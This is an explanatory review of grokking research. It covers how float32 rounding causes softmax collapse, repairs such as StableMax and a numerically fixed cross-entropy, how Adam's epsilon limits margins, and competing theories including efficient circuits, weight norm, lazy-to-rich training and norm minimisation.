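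Other researchers use StableMax in practice. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers of the reasoning models HRM and TRM trained them with a StableMax loss for better stability. The paper introduces two variants, StableMax3 and StableMax5, which are meant to regain some of softmax's accuracy. For positive logits, they use the Taylor series of the exponential up to the third or fifth power. StableMax3, for example, uses

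s₃(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

and for negative logits it uses 1/s₃(−x).

These variants partly bring back the rounding problem. With three classes and logits x, −x and −x, float32 rounding drops the wrong classes' terms from the sum once x reaches about 32 with StableMax3 or 14 with StableMax5. The logits of an unregularised network could reach either value during a long run.

### Other ways to limit the logits

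Any function that eventually grows more slowly than the exponential should have a similar effect to StableMax. Prieto and colleagues tested this with the second-order Taylor approximation, 1 + x + x²/2, which also led to grokking. This quadratic rises again as x becomes very negative, so they first subtracted the smallest logit from all the logits. Logits of 9, −9 and −9 become 18, 0 and 0 after the subtraction, then 181, 1 and 1 after the quadratic is applied, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.989.

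The Taylor softmax produced grokking sooner than StableMax or the penalty on logit size. But the gradient also passes through its subtraction, which adds a regularising effect similar to the penalty's. Prieto and colleagues therefore regard StableMax as the cleaner test.

Raising the softmax temperature, which means dividing all logits by a constant, did not prevent collapse. Even at a temperature of 100,000, collapse set in gradually because the network can make its logits larger to compensate. In a homogeneous network with three weight matrices, multiplying every weight by about 46 multiplies the logits by 100,000. Using a temperature worked for Thilak and colleagues only because their normalisation already imposed a fixed limit on the logits.

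Prieto and colleagues found that label smoothing prevented softmax collapse and led to some generalisation, but kept the network from generalising fully. They attribute this to the different solutions that the smoothed targets favour.

### Fixed cross-entropy: the same loss without the rounding error

Barron and colleagues published a repair in October 2026 that leaves the loss function unchanged. In terms of the margin m, the loss is still

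L = log(1 + exp(−m))

and its derivative with respect to m is the gradient on the correct logit:

gₜ = −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m))

Standard programs compute the same quantity as the predicted probability minus the target:

gₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) − 1

The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, but when m is large enough that 1 + exp(−m) rounds to 1, the standard one gives 1 − 1 = 0. The fixed expression gives −exp(−m), because exp(−m) is still in its numerator. Rounding its denominator to 1 causes a relative error of less than one part in ten million.

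The loss needs the same care. The program first adds up the wrong classes relative to the correct one, without the correct class's own term:

S = Σ exp(zⱼ − zₜ), summing over j ≠ t

It then returns L = log1p(S), which computes log(1 + S) without first rounding 1 + S. The correct logit affects the loss only through the differences zⱼ − zₜ, so automatic differentiation computes its gradient as minus the sum of the wrong-class gradients. The gradient entries therefore sum to zero again, up to ordinary rounding.

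For the logits 9, −9 and −9, S is 3.05 × 10⁻⁸. In float32, the fixed version returns a loss of 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ and a gradient of (−3.05, 1.52, 1.52) × 10⁻⁸, which match the values from exact arithmetic.

When the network misclassifies an example, one of the differences zⱼ − zₜ is positive and its exponential could overflow. The code of Barron and colleagues therefore subtracts the largest difference b before taking exponentials, and computes

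L = b + log1p(S′ + exp(−b) − 1)

where S′ is the sum of the shifted exponentials. The library function expm1 calculates exp(−b) − 1 accurately. When the correct logit is the largest, b is zero and the formula reduces to log1p(S).

In float32, the corrected gradient remains accurate up to a margin of about 88, where the exponentials become too small to store. The standard formula would need about 127 significant binary digits to reach that margin. Barron and colleagues say their version causes no meaningful slowdown.

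Maaz tested their first published code on random inputs and found an error. The code calculated log S and then applied softplus, log(1 + exp(x)), to the result. If every wrong logit is minus infinity, S is zero. In that case the code returned the right output, but its gradients were "not a number", the value that programs return for undefined results.

This case occurs in ordinary transformers. When a language model applies attention to the first token of a text, it sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, leaving only one finite score. Standard softmax handles this correctly. Maaz solved the problem by applying log1p directly to S, since log1p has a slope of 1 at zero.

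Barron and colleagues have corrected their code in the same way. They report that the error was never in the internal code that produced their results, and that an AI agent appears to have introduced it while simplifying the code for publication.

### The comparison on addition modulo 31

Barron and colleagues compared the repairs on a one-layer transformer of width 64, trained on half of the 961 pairs modulo 31 for 10,000 epochs using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. They varied the loss, the precision of the logits in the loss calculation and Adam's ε. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent over three to five seeds. The last column lists the average final margins in the same order of ε.

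| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, bf16 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.9 ± 2.4 | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Fixed, float32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Fixed, float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 1.1 | 99.0 ± 2.0 | 17.9, 27.4, 36.8 |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 | 5.1, 5.6, 5.8 |
| Standard, float32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 | 13.0, 15.1, 12.7 |
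| Standard, float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 | 17.9, 27.4, 30.1 |
| Zero-sum projection, float32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 | 17.0, 18.9, 18.9 |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3 ± 4.7 | 95.6 ± 2.0 | 97.3 ± 4.3 | 3,200, 5,661, 6,313 |
| StableMax, float64 | 97.4 ± 4.2 | 96.7 ± 5.3 | 95.6 ± 2.7 | 3,170, 21,252, 2,322 |

The fixed loss gave nearly the same results in all three formats. This is most striking for bf16, where the logits themselves were imprecise because neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A logit error of half that distance changes a small gradient by only about 6%, whereas rounding in the standard formula removes the gradient entirely.

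At the default ε, the standard loss in float64 did as well as the fixed loss. With weight decay and ordinary settings, the main advantage of the fixed loss is that it does not need float64. At ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the standard loss failed in some runs when it reached the limit of float64 precision, though its average accuracy of 97.2% is within the variation of the fixed loss's 99.0%.

With 31 classes, the zero-sum projection restores only about 3% of the correct logit's gradient, and test accuracy stayed below 50% at the two smaller values of ε. The missing gradient matters little at the default ε, because the margin would stop growing about two units above the cliff anyway. At ε = 10⁻¹², the margin would normally reach about 27, but with the projection it stopped near 19. The projection therefore helps with the spikes, which Liu and colleagues designed it to address, but not with the stall.

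Barron and colleagues write that StableMax lags behind their loss at every ε, but the averages differ by only 2 to 4 points, with standard deviations of a similar size and at most five seeds. StableMax was no more accurate in float64 than in float32, so rounding is unlikely to explain the gap.

The setting of the comparison also favours the fixed loss. Prieto and colleagues developed StableMax to make networks grok without regularisation, but these runs used strong weight decay, which already prevents a permanent stall. Barron and colleagues are also comparing their own method with its competitors. Maaz checked the functions independently but did not train any networks with them.

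They also compared the fixed and standard losses on four tasks at ε = 10⁻¹²:

| Task | Network | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| a + b modulo 113 | One-layer transformer | 1 |
| a + b modulo 31 | One-layer transformer | 1 |
| a² + b² modulo 97 | Two-layer fully connected network | 0.2 |
| a³ + b modulo 97 | Two-layer fully connected network | 0.2 |

In all four cases, the standard float32 loss spiked when the margin reached the cliff. The fixed float32 loss matched the standard float64 loss, and training with it reached about 100% test accuracy. The result therefore holds for more than one kind of network. However, this ε is 10,000 times smaller than the default, which lets the margins grow much further past the cliff than they normally would.

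None of these runs repeats the setup that originally stalled. To do that, one would train Prieto and colleagues' network on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 with the fixed loss, no weight decay and a very small ε. If the network grokked, rounding alone would have caused the stall. If it did not, StableMax must have helped by changing the objective.

### Why the margin stops near log(1/ε)

With the fixed loss and weight decay, the final margins were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for the three values of ε. Barron and colleagues predicted these values from the balance between weight decay and Adam's step, at which the AdamW update for a weight θ with gradient g is zero:

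g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

The learning rate and both β values have dropped out. Solving for the size of the gradient gives

|g| = ελ|θ| / (1 − λ|θ|)

After memorisation, the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−m). Taking logarithms then gives

m ≈ log(1/ε) + log((1 − λ|θ|) / (λ|θ|))

The last term does not contain ε. It is zero when λ|θ| is 0.5 and about 2.2 when λ|θ| is 0.1, so the rule m ≈ log(1/ε) could be off by a few units. For the three runs, the rule gives 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8, all very close to the measurements.

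When the gradient is far below ε, the balance simplifies to |g| = ελ|θ|. Plain gradient descent would reach the same balance with a penalty of (ελ/2)‖θ‖² in the loss. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a weight decay of 1 in AdamW has the same balance point as a penalty of only (10⁻⁸/2)‖θ‖².

A repeating cycle of spikes can begin when this resting point is above the precision cliff. The cliff of a format with b significant binary digits is at b ln 2, so the margin settles below it only if

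ε > 2^(−b)

In float32, ε has to exceed about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to prevent softmax collapse, so 10⁻⁷ is large enough. Adam's default of 10⁻⁸ is six times too small and lets the logit margin settle about 1.8 units above the collapse threshold. In bf16, ε would have to exceed 0.004, which would slow Adam much earlier in training.

Barron and colleagues tested the rule over many more values of ε. They used the fixed loss in float32 and LaProp, a relative of Adam that divides each gradient by its typical size before averaging. With weight decay, the margins levelled off at log(1/ε). With ε set to zero, they grew until the gradients became too small for float32 to represent, at a margin of about 81. Without weight decay, the margins passed log(1/ε) and kept rising.

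The same reasoning explains the large margins with StableMax. If the correct logit is x and the 30 wrong ones are −x, the gradient on the correct logit is about 30/x³. It falls to 10⁻⁸ when x is about 1,440, a margin of about 2,900. The measured averages at this ε were 3,200 and 3,170. At ε = 10⁻¹², the gradient would fall to ε at a margin of about 62,000, which the networks did not reach in 10,000 epochs. The margins are large because the StableMax gradient shrinks slowly, and they are not in themselves a sign of instability.

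### Accurate arithmetic shortens the delay but does not remove it

Removing rounding errors shortens the delay between memorisation and generalisation if those errors have prolonged it. On addition modulo 31, networks grokked sooner with the fixed loss. Barron and colleagues plot the accuracy curves but do not report the average number of steps saved. They describe the result as faster grokking, so the networks still memorised before they generalised.

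Long delays also occur when the loss is accurate throughout. If Nanda and colleagues used float64 in their main runs, as Barron and colleagues imply, their delay of around 10,000 epochs cannot have come from softmax collapse. With a weight decay of 1 and the default ε, the margins should settle near 18, far below the level at which softmax collapses in float64.

In the runs with a fixed weight norm in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, the median network grokked only about 5% sooner in float64 than in float32 when no examples collapsed. When some examples did collapse, the float32 networks grokked sooner, so rounding errors do not always delay grokking.

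Rounding in the softmax cannot have much effect until the margins are nearly large enough for the loss to round to zero. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the network had already done much of its generalising by then, so any delay up to that point had another cause.

The length of the delay also depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks took much longer to grok when weight decay was weaker. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues tested whether the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay, so that halving one would double the other. Their networks spent longer overfitting at lower weight decay, but at very low values they generalised sooner than this rule predicts. Very high weight decay disrupted training.

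This could still partly reflect rounding, because weaker weight decay leaves the margins for longer above the threshold where float32 rounds the loss to zero. Repeating the sweep with the repaired loss would show how much of the dependence remains. Prieto and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay with ⊥Grad and with the shorter number codes, but neither method makes the softmax more accurate.

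## What the numerical results leave of other theories of grokking

Repairing the softmax can let a stalled network learn again, but it does not explain why the network then learns the general rule, or why there are long delays in runs whose loss was accurate throughout. The table summarizes the answers from several other theories, with the numerical account in the last row.

| Theory | Why training prefers a general solution | Why it comes late | Why it may never come |
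|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient circuits | It needs smaller weights for the same logits | It takes longer to learn | Memorising is cheaper, as with very little data |
| A suitable weight norm | Good solutions lie in a narrow range of norms | The norm falls slowly | The norm never reaches the range |
| From fixed to learned features | Late training favours large margins, which suit some tasks | The initial features suffice until the weights have shrunk | Nothing shrinks the weights |
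| Norm minimisation | It has the smallest norm among exact fits | Weight decay acts slowly | There is no weight decay |
| Logit growth and softmax collapse | No answer of its own | Updates mostly scale the logits | Rounding removes the useful gradient |

### Efficient circuits

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, describe a hypothesis by Varma and colleagues about networks that contain two circuits, or sets of weights that each compute an answer. One circuit has memorised the training examples and the other applies the general rule. According to the hypothesis, grokking occurs when the general circuit has a smaller weight norm but takes longer to learn. When Varma and colleagues broke part of this condition, their networks generalised differently, as the hypothesis predicts.

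If both circuits are homogeneous of degree 3, their logits grow with the cube of their norm. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a norm of 40 to reach a margin of 10, and the general circuit needs a norm of 30. The penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² is then 800λ for the memorising circuit and 450λ for the general one, so weight decay favours the general circuit even though both fit the training data equally well.

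StableMax networks grokked without weight decay while their norm rose, so weight decay cannot be necessary for grokking. But efficiency may still explain why training leads to the general circuit rather than the memorising one. In the example, at a norm of 40, the general circuit reaches a margin of 10 × (40/30)³ ≈ 23.7, compared with 10 for the memorising circuit. The general circuit therefore has the lower loss whenever the two norms are equal, even without a penalty on the weights.

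The same holds for StableMax. Its loss on a well-fitted example falls roughly as the inverse square of the logits, so a circuit that gets larger logits from the same norm has an advantage. Testing this explanation would require measuring each circuit's norm separately, but Prieto and colleagues report only the norm of the whole network.

Weight size and softmax collapse could each explain the effect of dataset size. Memorising more examples should require larger weights, while the rule for addition stays the same, so the general circuit's advantage should grow with the training set. The numerical account predicts the same trend, because larger training sets postpone softmax collapse.

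### Fourier structure without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found that their grokked transformers added numbers by means of trigonometric functions. A network can do this by giving each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for some whole number k, the frequency. The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. With k = 1, the two neighbouring answers score only 0.0015 less, so a network with this frequency alone would need enormous weights to be confident. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that nearly matches at one frequency usually does badly at another. The weights of such a network contain only a few frequencies, a pattern known as Fourier sparsity.

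Nanda and colleagues also described a late clean-up phase, in which weight decay removes what the network had memorised. Prieto and colleagues found similar sparsity in a StableMax network, which suggests that the structure can form without that phase.

Their check cannot show whether the memorised part had disappeared or had only become small compared with a growing general part. Either would be enough for perfect test accuracy. Removing the main frequencies from the logits could distinguish the two. If the network then still did better on training examples than on test examples, some memorisation would have survived.

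Margin maximisation, which does not require weight decay, is another possible source of this structure. In a study mentioned by Lyu and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues derived formulas for the weights of two-layer networks by assuming that training eventually maximises the margin.

The results with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, are harder to explain with the numerical account. According to Prieto and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking in transformers with this penalty, although it also opposes weight growth. Prieto and colleagues suggest that L1 can be too weak to prevent collapse. Scaling a network changes its large weights more than its small ones, whereas L1 pulls all weights towards zero equally.

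A rough calculation for a homogeneous network casts doubt on this. Under L1, scaling up the weights stops lowering the total loss when

−θ·∇L = λ‖θ‖₁

where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. At the float32 cliff, with three weight matrices and logit gaps of about 20, the left-hand side is about 3 × 20 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 weights of average size 0.05, even λ = 10⁻⁶ makes the right-hand side 0.005, more than a thousand times as large. L1 should therefore stop the growth long before collapse.

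The networks may instead have failed because L1 favours different solutions from weight decay. That would fit a theory of efficient circuits, since which circuit is more efficient depends on how the penalty measures the weights. Training with L1 and an accurate loss would show whether rounding plays any part.

### Is the weight norm the right quantity?

*Omnigrok* attributes the delay to the weight norm. In this theory, networks generalise well only in a narrow range of norms, the "Goldilocks zone". Grokking occurs when the initial weights are too large and weight decay slowly shrinks them into that range. This would explain why larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both lengthen the delay.

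Lyu and colleagues confirmed both effects on addition modulo 97, using a two-layer network and plain gradient descent. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, the network fitted its training data within a million steps and generalised after about ten million. Multiplying the initial weights by up to 100 delayed the jump in test accuracy.

But they also object that the theory does not explain why the zone should exist. Rescaling a homogeneous network does not change its predictions, so any classifier that exists at one norm exists at every other, and the norm can matter only through its effect on training. The StableMax networks generalised while their norm rose, which is further evidence that the norm does not have to fall within a fixed range.

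In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong Xuan Khanh trained two-layer networks with AdamW on 40% of the pairs and rescaled the weights after each step to hold the norm at a chosen value. In the range without softmax collapse, the time to generalise grew exponentially with the norm, by about 15% per unit modulo 59 and 10% per unit modulo 97.

Khanh saved networks at step 800, after they had memorised the training data, and continued training them at different norms. On arithmetic modulo 59, they needed a further 7,200 steps to generalise with the norm unchanged, about 24,200 with it 15% higher, and 1,525 with it lowered by the same factor. The rescaling itself did not cause this difference, so the norm does affect the delay, at least in these networks.

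But larger weights also produce larger logits. To separate the two, Khanh kept the weight norm fixed and divided the logits by a temperature τ before computing the loss. In the table, the logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after this division, and the steps are medians over 12 seeds.

| Weight norm | τ | Logit scale, modulo 59 | Steps to generalise, modulo 59 | Logit scale, modulo 97 | Steps to generalise, modulo 97 |
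|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 31.7 | 1,775 |
| 15% higher | 1 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 43.0 | 6,050 |
| 15% higher | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 | 35.1 | 3,050 |
| 15% higher | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 | 31.5 | 2,188 |
| 15% higher | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 29.1 | 1,762 |

Returning the logit scale to its baseline removed 83% of the added delay on the modulo 59 task and 89% on the modulo 97 task. Memorisation took about 200 steps regardless of temperature.

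Slower turning could account for part of the remaining difference, since under Adam a weight vector that is 15% longer takes about 15% more steps to turn by the same angle. Adding 15% to the baseline delay would account for about a third of that difference modulo 59 and half of it modulo 97.

These results support the numerical account's claim that large logits cause the delay, but not its claim that rounding does, because the delay grew without any softmax collapse. They also do not explain how large logits slow a network trained with Adam, since Adam largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the gradients.

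One possibility is that larger logits concentrate the gradient on fewer examples. With two classes and margins of 10 and 12, the first example has about 7 times the gradient of the second. Multiplying the logits by 1.44, as the higher norm did modulo 59, raises that ratio to about 18. The network then learns mostly from its least certain examples, which might give it less information about the general rule.

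The logit scale is not the whole explanation either. Khanh also kept the total norm fixed and moved part of it from the embedding layer, which turns the input numbers into vectors, to the output layer. This cut the time to generalise on arithmetic modulo 97 from 1,975 steps to 1,150, although the logit scale stayed near 32. Raising the temperature also shortened the delay in a transformer, but the logits varied too erratically to estimate how much of the effect they explained.

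Squared error ties the logits to fixed targets, so the temperature hardly changed their scale. A 15% higher norm still multiplied the time to generalise by 1.9 when the modulus was 59 and by 1.7 when it was 97, about half the effect under cross-entropy. The norm must therefore also affect training in some way that does not depend on the logit scale.

### From lazy training to feature learning

In lazy training, a network fits its data with very small relative changes to its weights. Its features stay close to those it started with, and it behaves like a linear classifier on top of them. In rich training, the features themselves change. Several theories explain grokking as a late transition from lazy to rich training.

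Lyu and colleagues proved that this can happen in homogeneous networks with large initial weights and a small weight decay λ. Suppose the initial weights are αθ₀, where α is large, and all outputs start at zero. In a network of degree D, the logits grow with the D-th power of the weight norm, so a tiny turn of the weight vector changes the logits enough to fit the training data.

Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the norm roughly as α exp(−λt), where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The direction of the weights hardly changes during this time. When the norm is no longer large, tiny turns stop being enough and the network has to change its features. This happens around

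t = (1/λ) log α

Shortly before this time, the network makes the same predictions as a maximum-margin linear classifier on its initial features. Shortly after, its weights approach a direction that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin over the whole network. As α grows, the transition becomes very short compared with the wait before it. This could explain why generalisation is sudden, which Prieto and colleagues leave open.

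In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. They used squared error with α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.1. With these settings, the formula puts the drop in test loss at about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped after about a million. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large α, so a difference of about a factor of four is reasonable.

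Rounding in the softmax plays no role in that delay, and the theory does not depend on it for cross-entropy either. The proof shows that the smallest margin in the lazy phase of a two-class network is at most about log(α/λ). This bound is about 13.8 for α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the most extreme initialisation in the paper's modular addition runs, which is below the float32 threshold of 16.6.

The change to rich training does not always improve a network. Lyu and colleagues showed this with a simple linear network in which early training favours weights spread over many inputs and late training favours a few large weights. When only 3 of 100,000 inputs mattered, test accuracy rose to 100% late in training. When the labels suited the early solution instead, test accuracy first reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. So even with accurate gradients, training may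 lead a network to a solution that does not generalise.

### Scaling the outputs

Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar theory at about the same time. They controlled how lazy training is by multiplying the network's outputs by a constant. The larger the constant, the less the weights have to change to fit the data.

Prieto and colleagues varied the constant that scales a network's outputs, without using regularisation. In shallow networks trained with squared error, which also generalise with unscaled outputs, the constant changed the length of the delay before generalisation. In deeper networks trained with squared error, and in networks trained with cross-entropy, it changed only the time at which they overfitted, and no value led to grokking.

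For cross-entropy, Prieto and colleagues attribute delayed generalization to softmax collapse, because large outputs bring the margins closer to the limit of floating-point precision. Their MNIST runs with scaled-up weights support this. A theory of lazy training that assumes exact arithmetic would not account for this effect.

But softmax collapse cannot explain why the deeper networks with squared error failed, since squared error has no softmax. They may have failed because the gradient of squared error is zero once a network fits every target exactly. Without weight decay or noise, the weights then stop changing, even in exact arithmetic. These failures show that output scaling alone does not produce grokking. They do not contradict the proof by Lyu and colleagues, in which weight decay ends the lazy phase.

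### Grokking without softmax or Adam

The numerical account does not cover grokking with squared error. Prieto and colleagues cite work by Gromov and others in which shallow networks grokked with this loss and no regularisation. They also cite Mallinar and colleagues, who found that grokking is not specific to neural networks or gradient-based training. An optimizer such as Adam cannot cause the delay in models trained without gradients.

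A linear model with two weights is enough to produce a long delay. It predicts w·x, and its weights start at (4, 0). The only training example is x = (1, 1) with target 2, and a test example is x = (1, 0) with target 1. Training minimises half the squared error by gradient descent, with learning rate 0.1 and weight decay 10⁻³.

After about 24 steps, the weights are close to (3, −1). The training prediction is almost exactly 2, but the test prediction is 3. The training example is now fitted, so only weight decay moves the weights along the line of solutions w₁ + w₂ = 2, towards the one with the smallest norm, (1, 1). The test error falls below 0.1 after about 30,000 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles this time, and without weight decay the test prediction stays at 3.

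In this example, weight decay determines which solution training settles on, how long that takes and whether it happens at all. Recent theories extend the idea to neural networks. According to *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Boursier and colleagues (2025) and *The Geometry of Grokking* treat late training as norm minimisation among solutions with zero loss. Liu and colleagues list the theory of Boursier and colleagues and Tian's 2026 work on how features emerge among the theories that attribute grokking to weight decay.

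Repairing the softmax does not refute such theories for networks trained with weight decay. Barron and colleagues combined an accurate loss with weight decay and still saw networks memorise before they generalised. The StableMax runs refute only the stronger claim that grokking always requires weight decay.

Noise can also move a network from one solution to another. Lyu and colleagues discuss training on squared error with random noise added to the targets at each step. When a simple linear network learns a rule that depends on only a few inputs, training first reaches a solution that fits the data but generalises badly. The noise then slowly pushes the weights towards flatter solutions, and the network groks if the learning rate is small enough. This requires neither weight decay nor Adam. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that loss spikes help by moving a network to flatter regions,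 though a spike is a much larger disturbance than the added noise.

### The estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ steps

The numerical account is strongest for cross-entropy without weight decay, where nothing limits the logits. Even there, exact arithmetic might not be enough for the network to generalize in a practical number of steps. The estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ gradient-descent steps that Liu and colleagues cite comes from an experiment by Lyu and colleagues with the same two-layer network on 40% of the pairs modulo 97, this time without weight decay. Training was too slow with a constant learning rate, so they divided it by the current loss, which raises the learning rate as the loss shrinks. They plotted accuracy against t, the running sum of the learning rates. Test accuracy was still near 0% at t = 10¹⁰⁰ and reached 100% only around t = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

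In that run, generalisation only begins at 10¹⁰⁰, which is not the number of steps taken. At a constant learning rate of 0.002, the value used with weight decay, the network would need 5 × 10¹⁰² steps to reach that point. With weight decay, the same kind of network generalised after about 10⁷ steps.

The time is so long because the direction of the weights improves extremely slowly. For linear logistic regression, Lyu and colleagues quote a rate of convergence to the maximum-margin solution of

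log log t / log t

Up to a constant factor, the remaining error is 0.19 at t = 10⁶, 0.024 at t = 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.0004 at t = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A network that generalises only once this error is small therefore has to train for an exponentially long time.

The margins also become far too large for standard number formats. They grow roughly as the natural logarithm of t. This logarithm is about 230 when test accuracy begins to rise and 23,000 when it reaches 100%. Even 230 is far above the float64 cliff, and at a margin of about 745 even the fixed cross-entropy underflows in float64. A program can follow the whole transition only if it stores the loss and gradients in a logarithmic or rescaled form.

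This may be why float64 did not help Prieto and colleagues when they trained on 40% of the pairs. If their network also had to reach a margin of 230 before generalising, it would have collapsed in float64 long before that. However, they used Adam and a deeper network, which may make it possible to generalise at smaller margins.

Generalisation does not always require such enormous margins. The network that Barron and colleagues trained on a² + b² modulo 97, with Adam and no weight decay, did much of its generalising before its margin reached the float32 cliff. The estimate of 10¹⁰⁰ therefore applies to one network trained with plain gradient descent, not to cross-entropy in general.

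StableMax prevents softmax collapse, but it also keeps the gradients large, which avoids the exponentially slow phase. This weakens the support that Prieto and colleagues find in their StableMax experiments for the hypothesis that gradient descent leads to grokking by default unless softmax collapse stops it. With standard cross-entropy, exact arithmetic and a constant learning rate, the network of Lyu and colleagues would eventually generalise, but no experiment could run long enough to show this.
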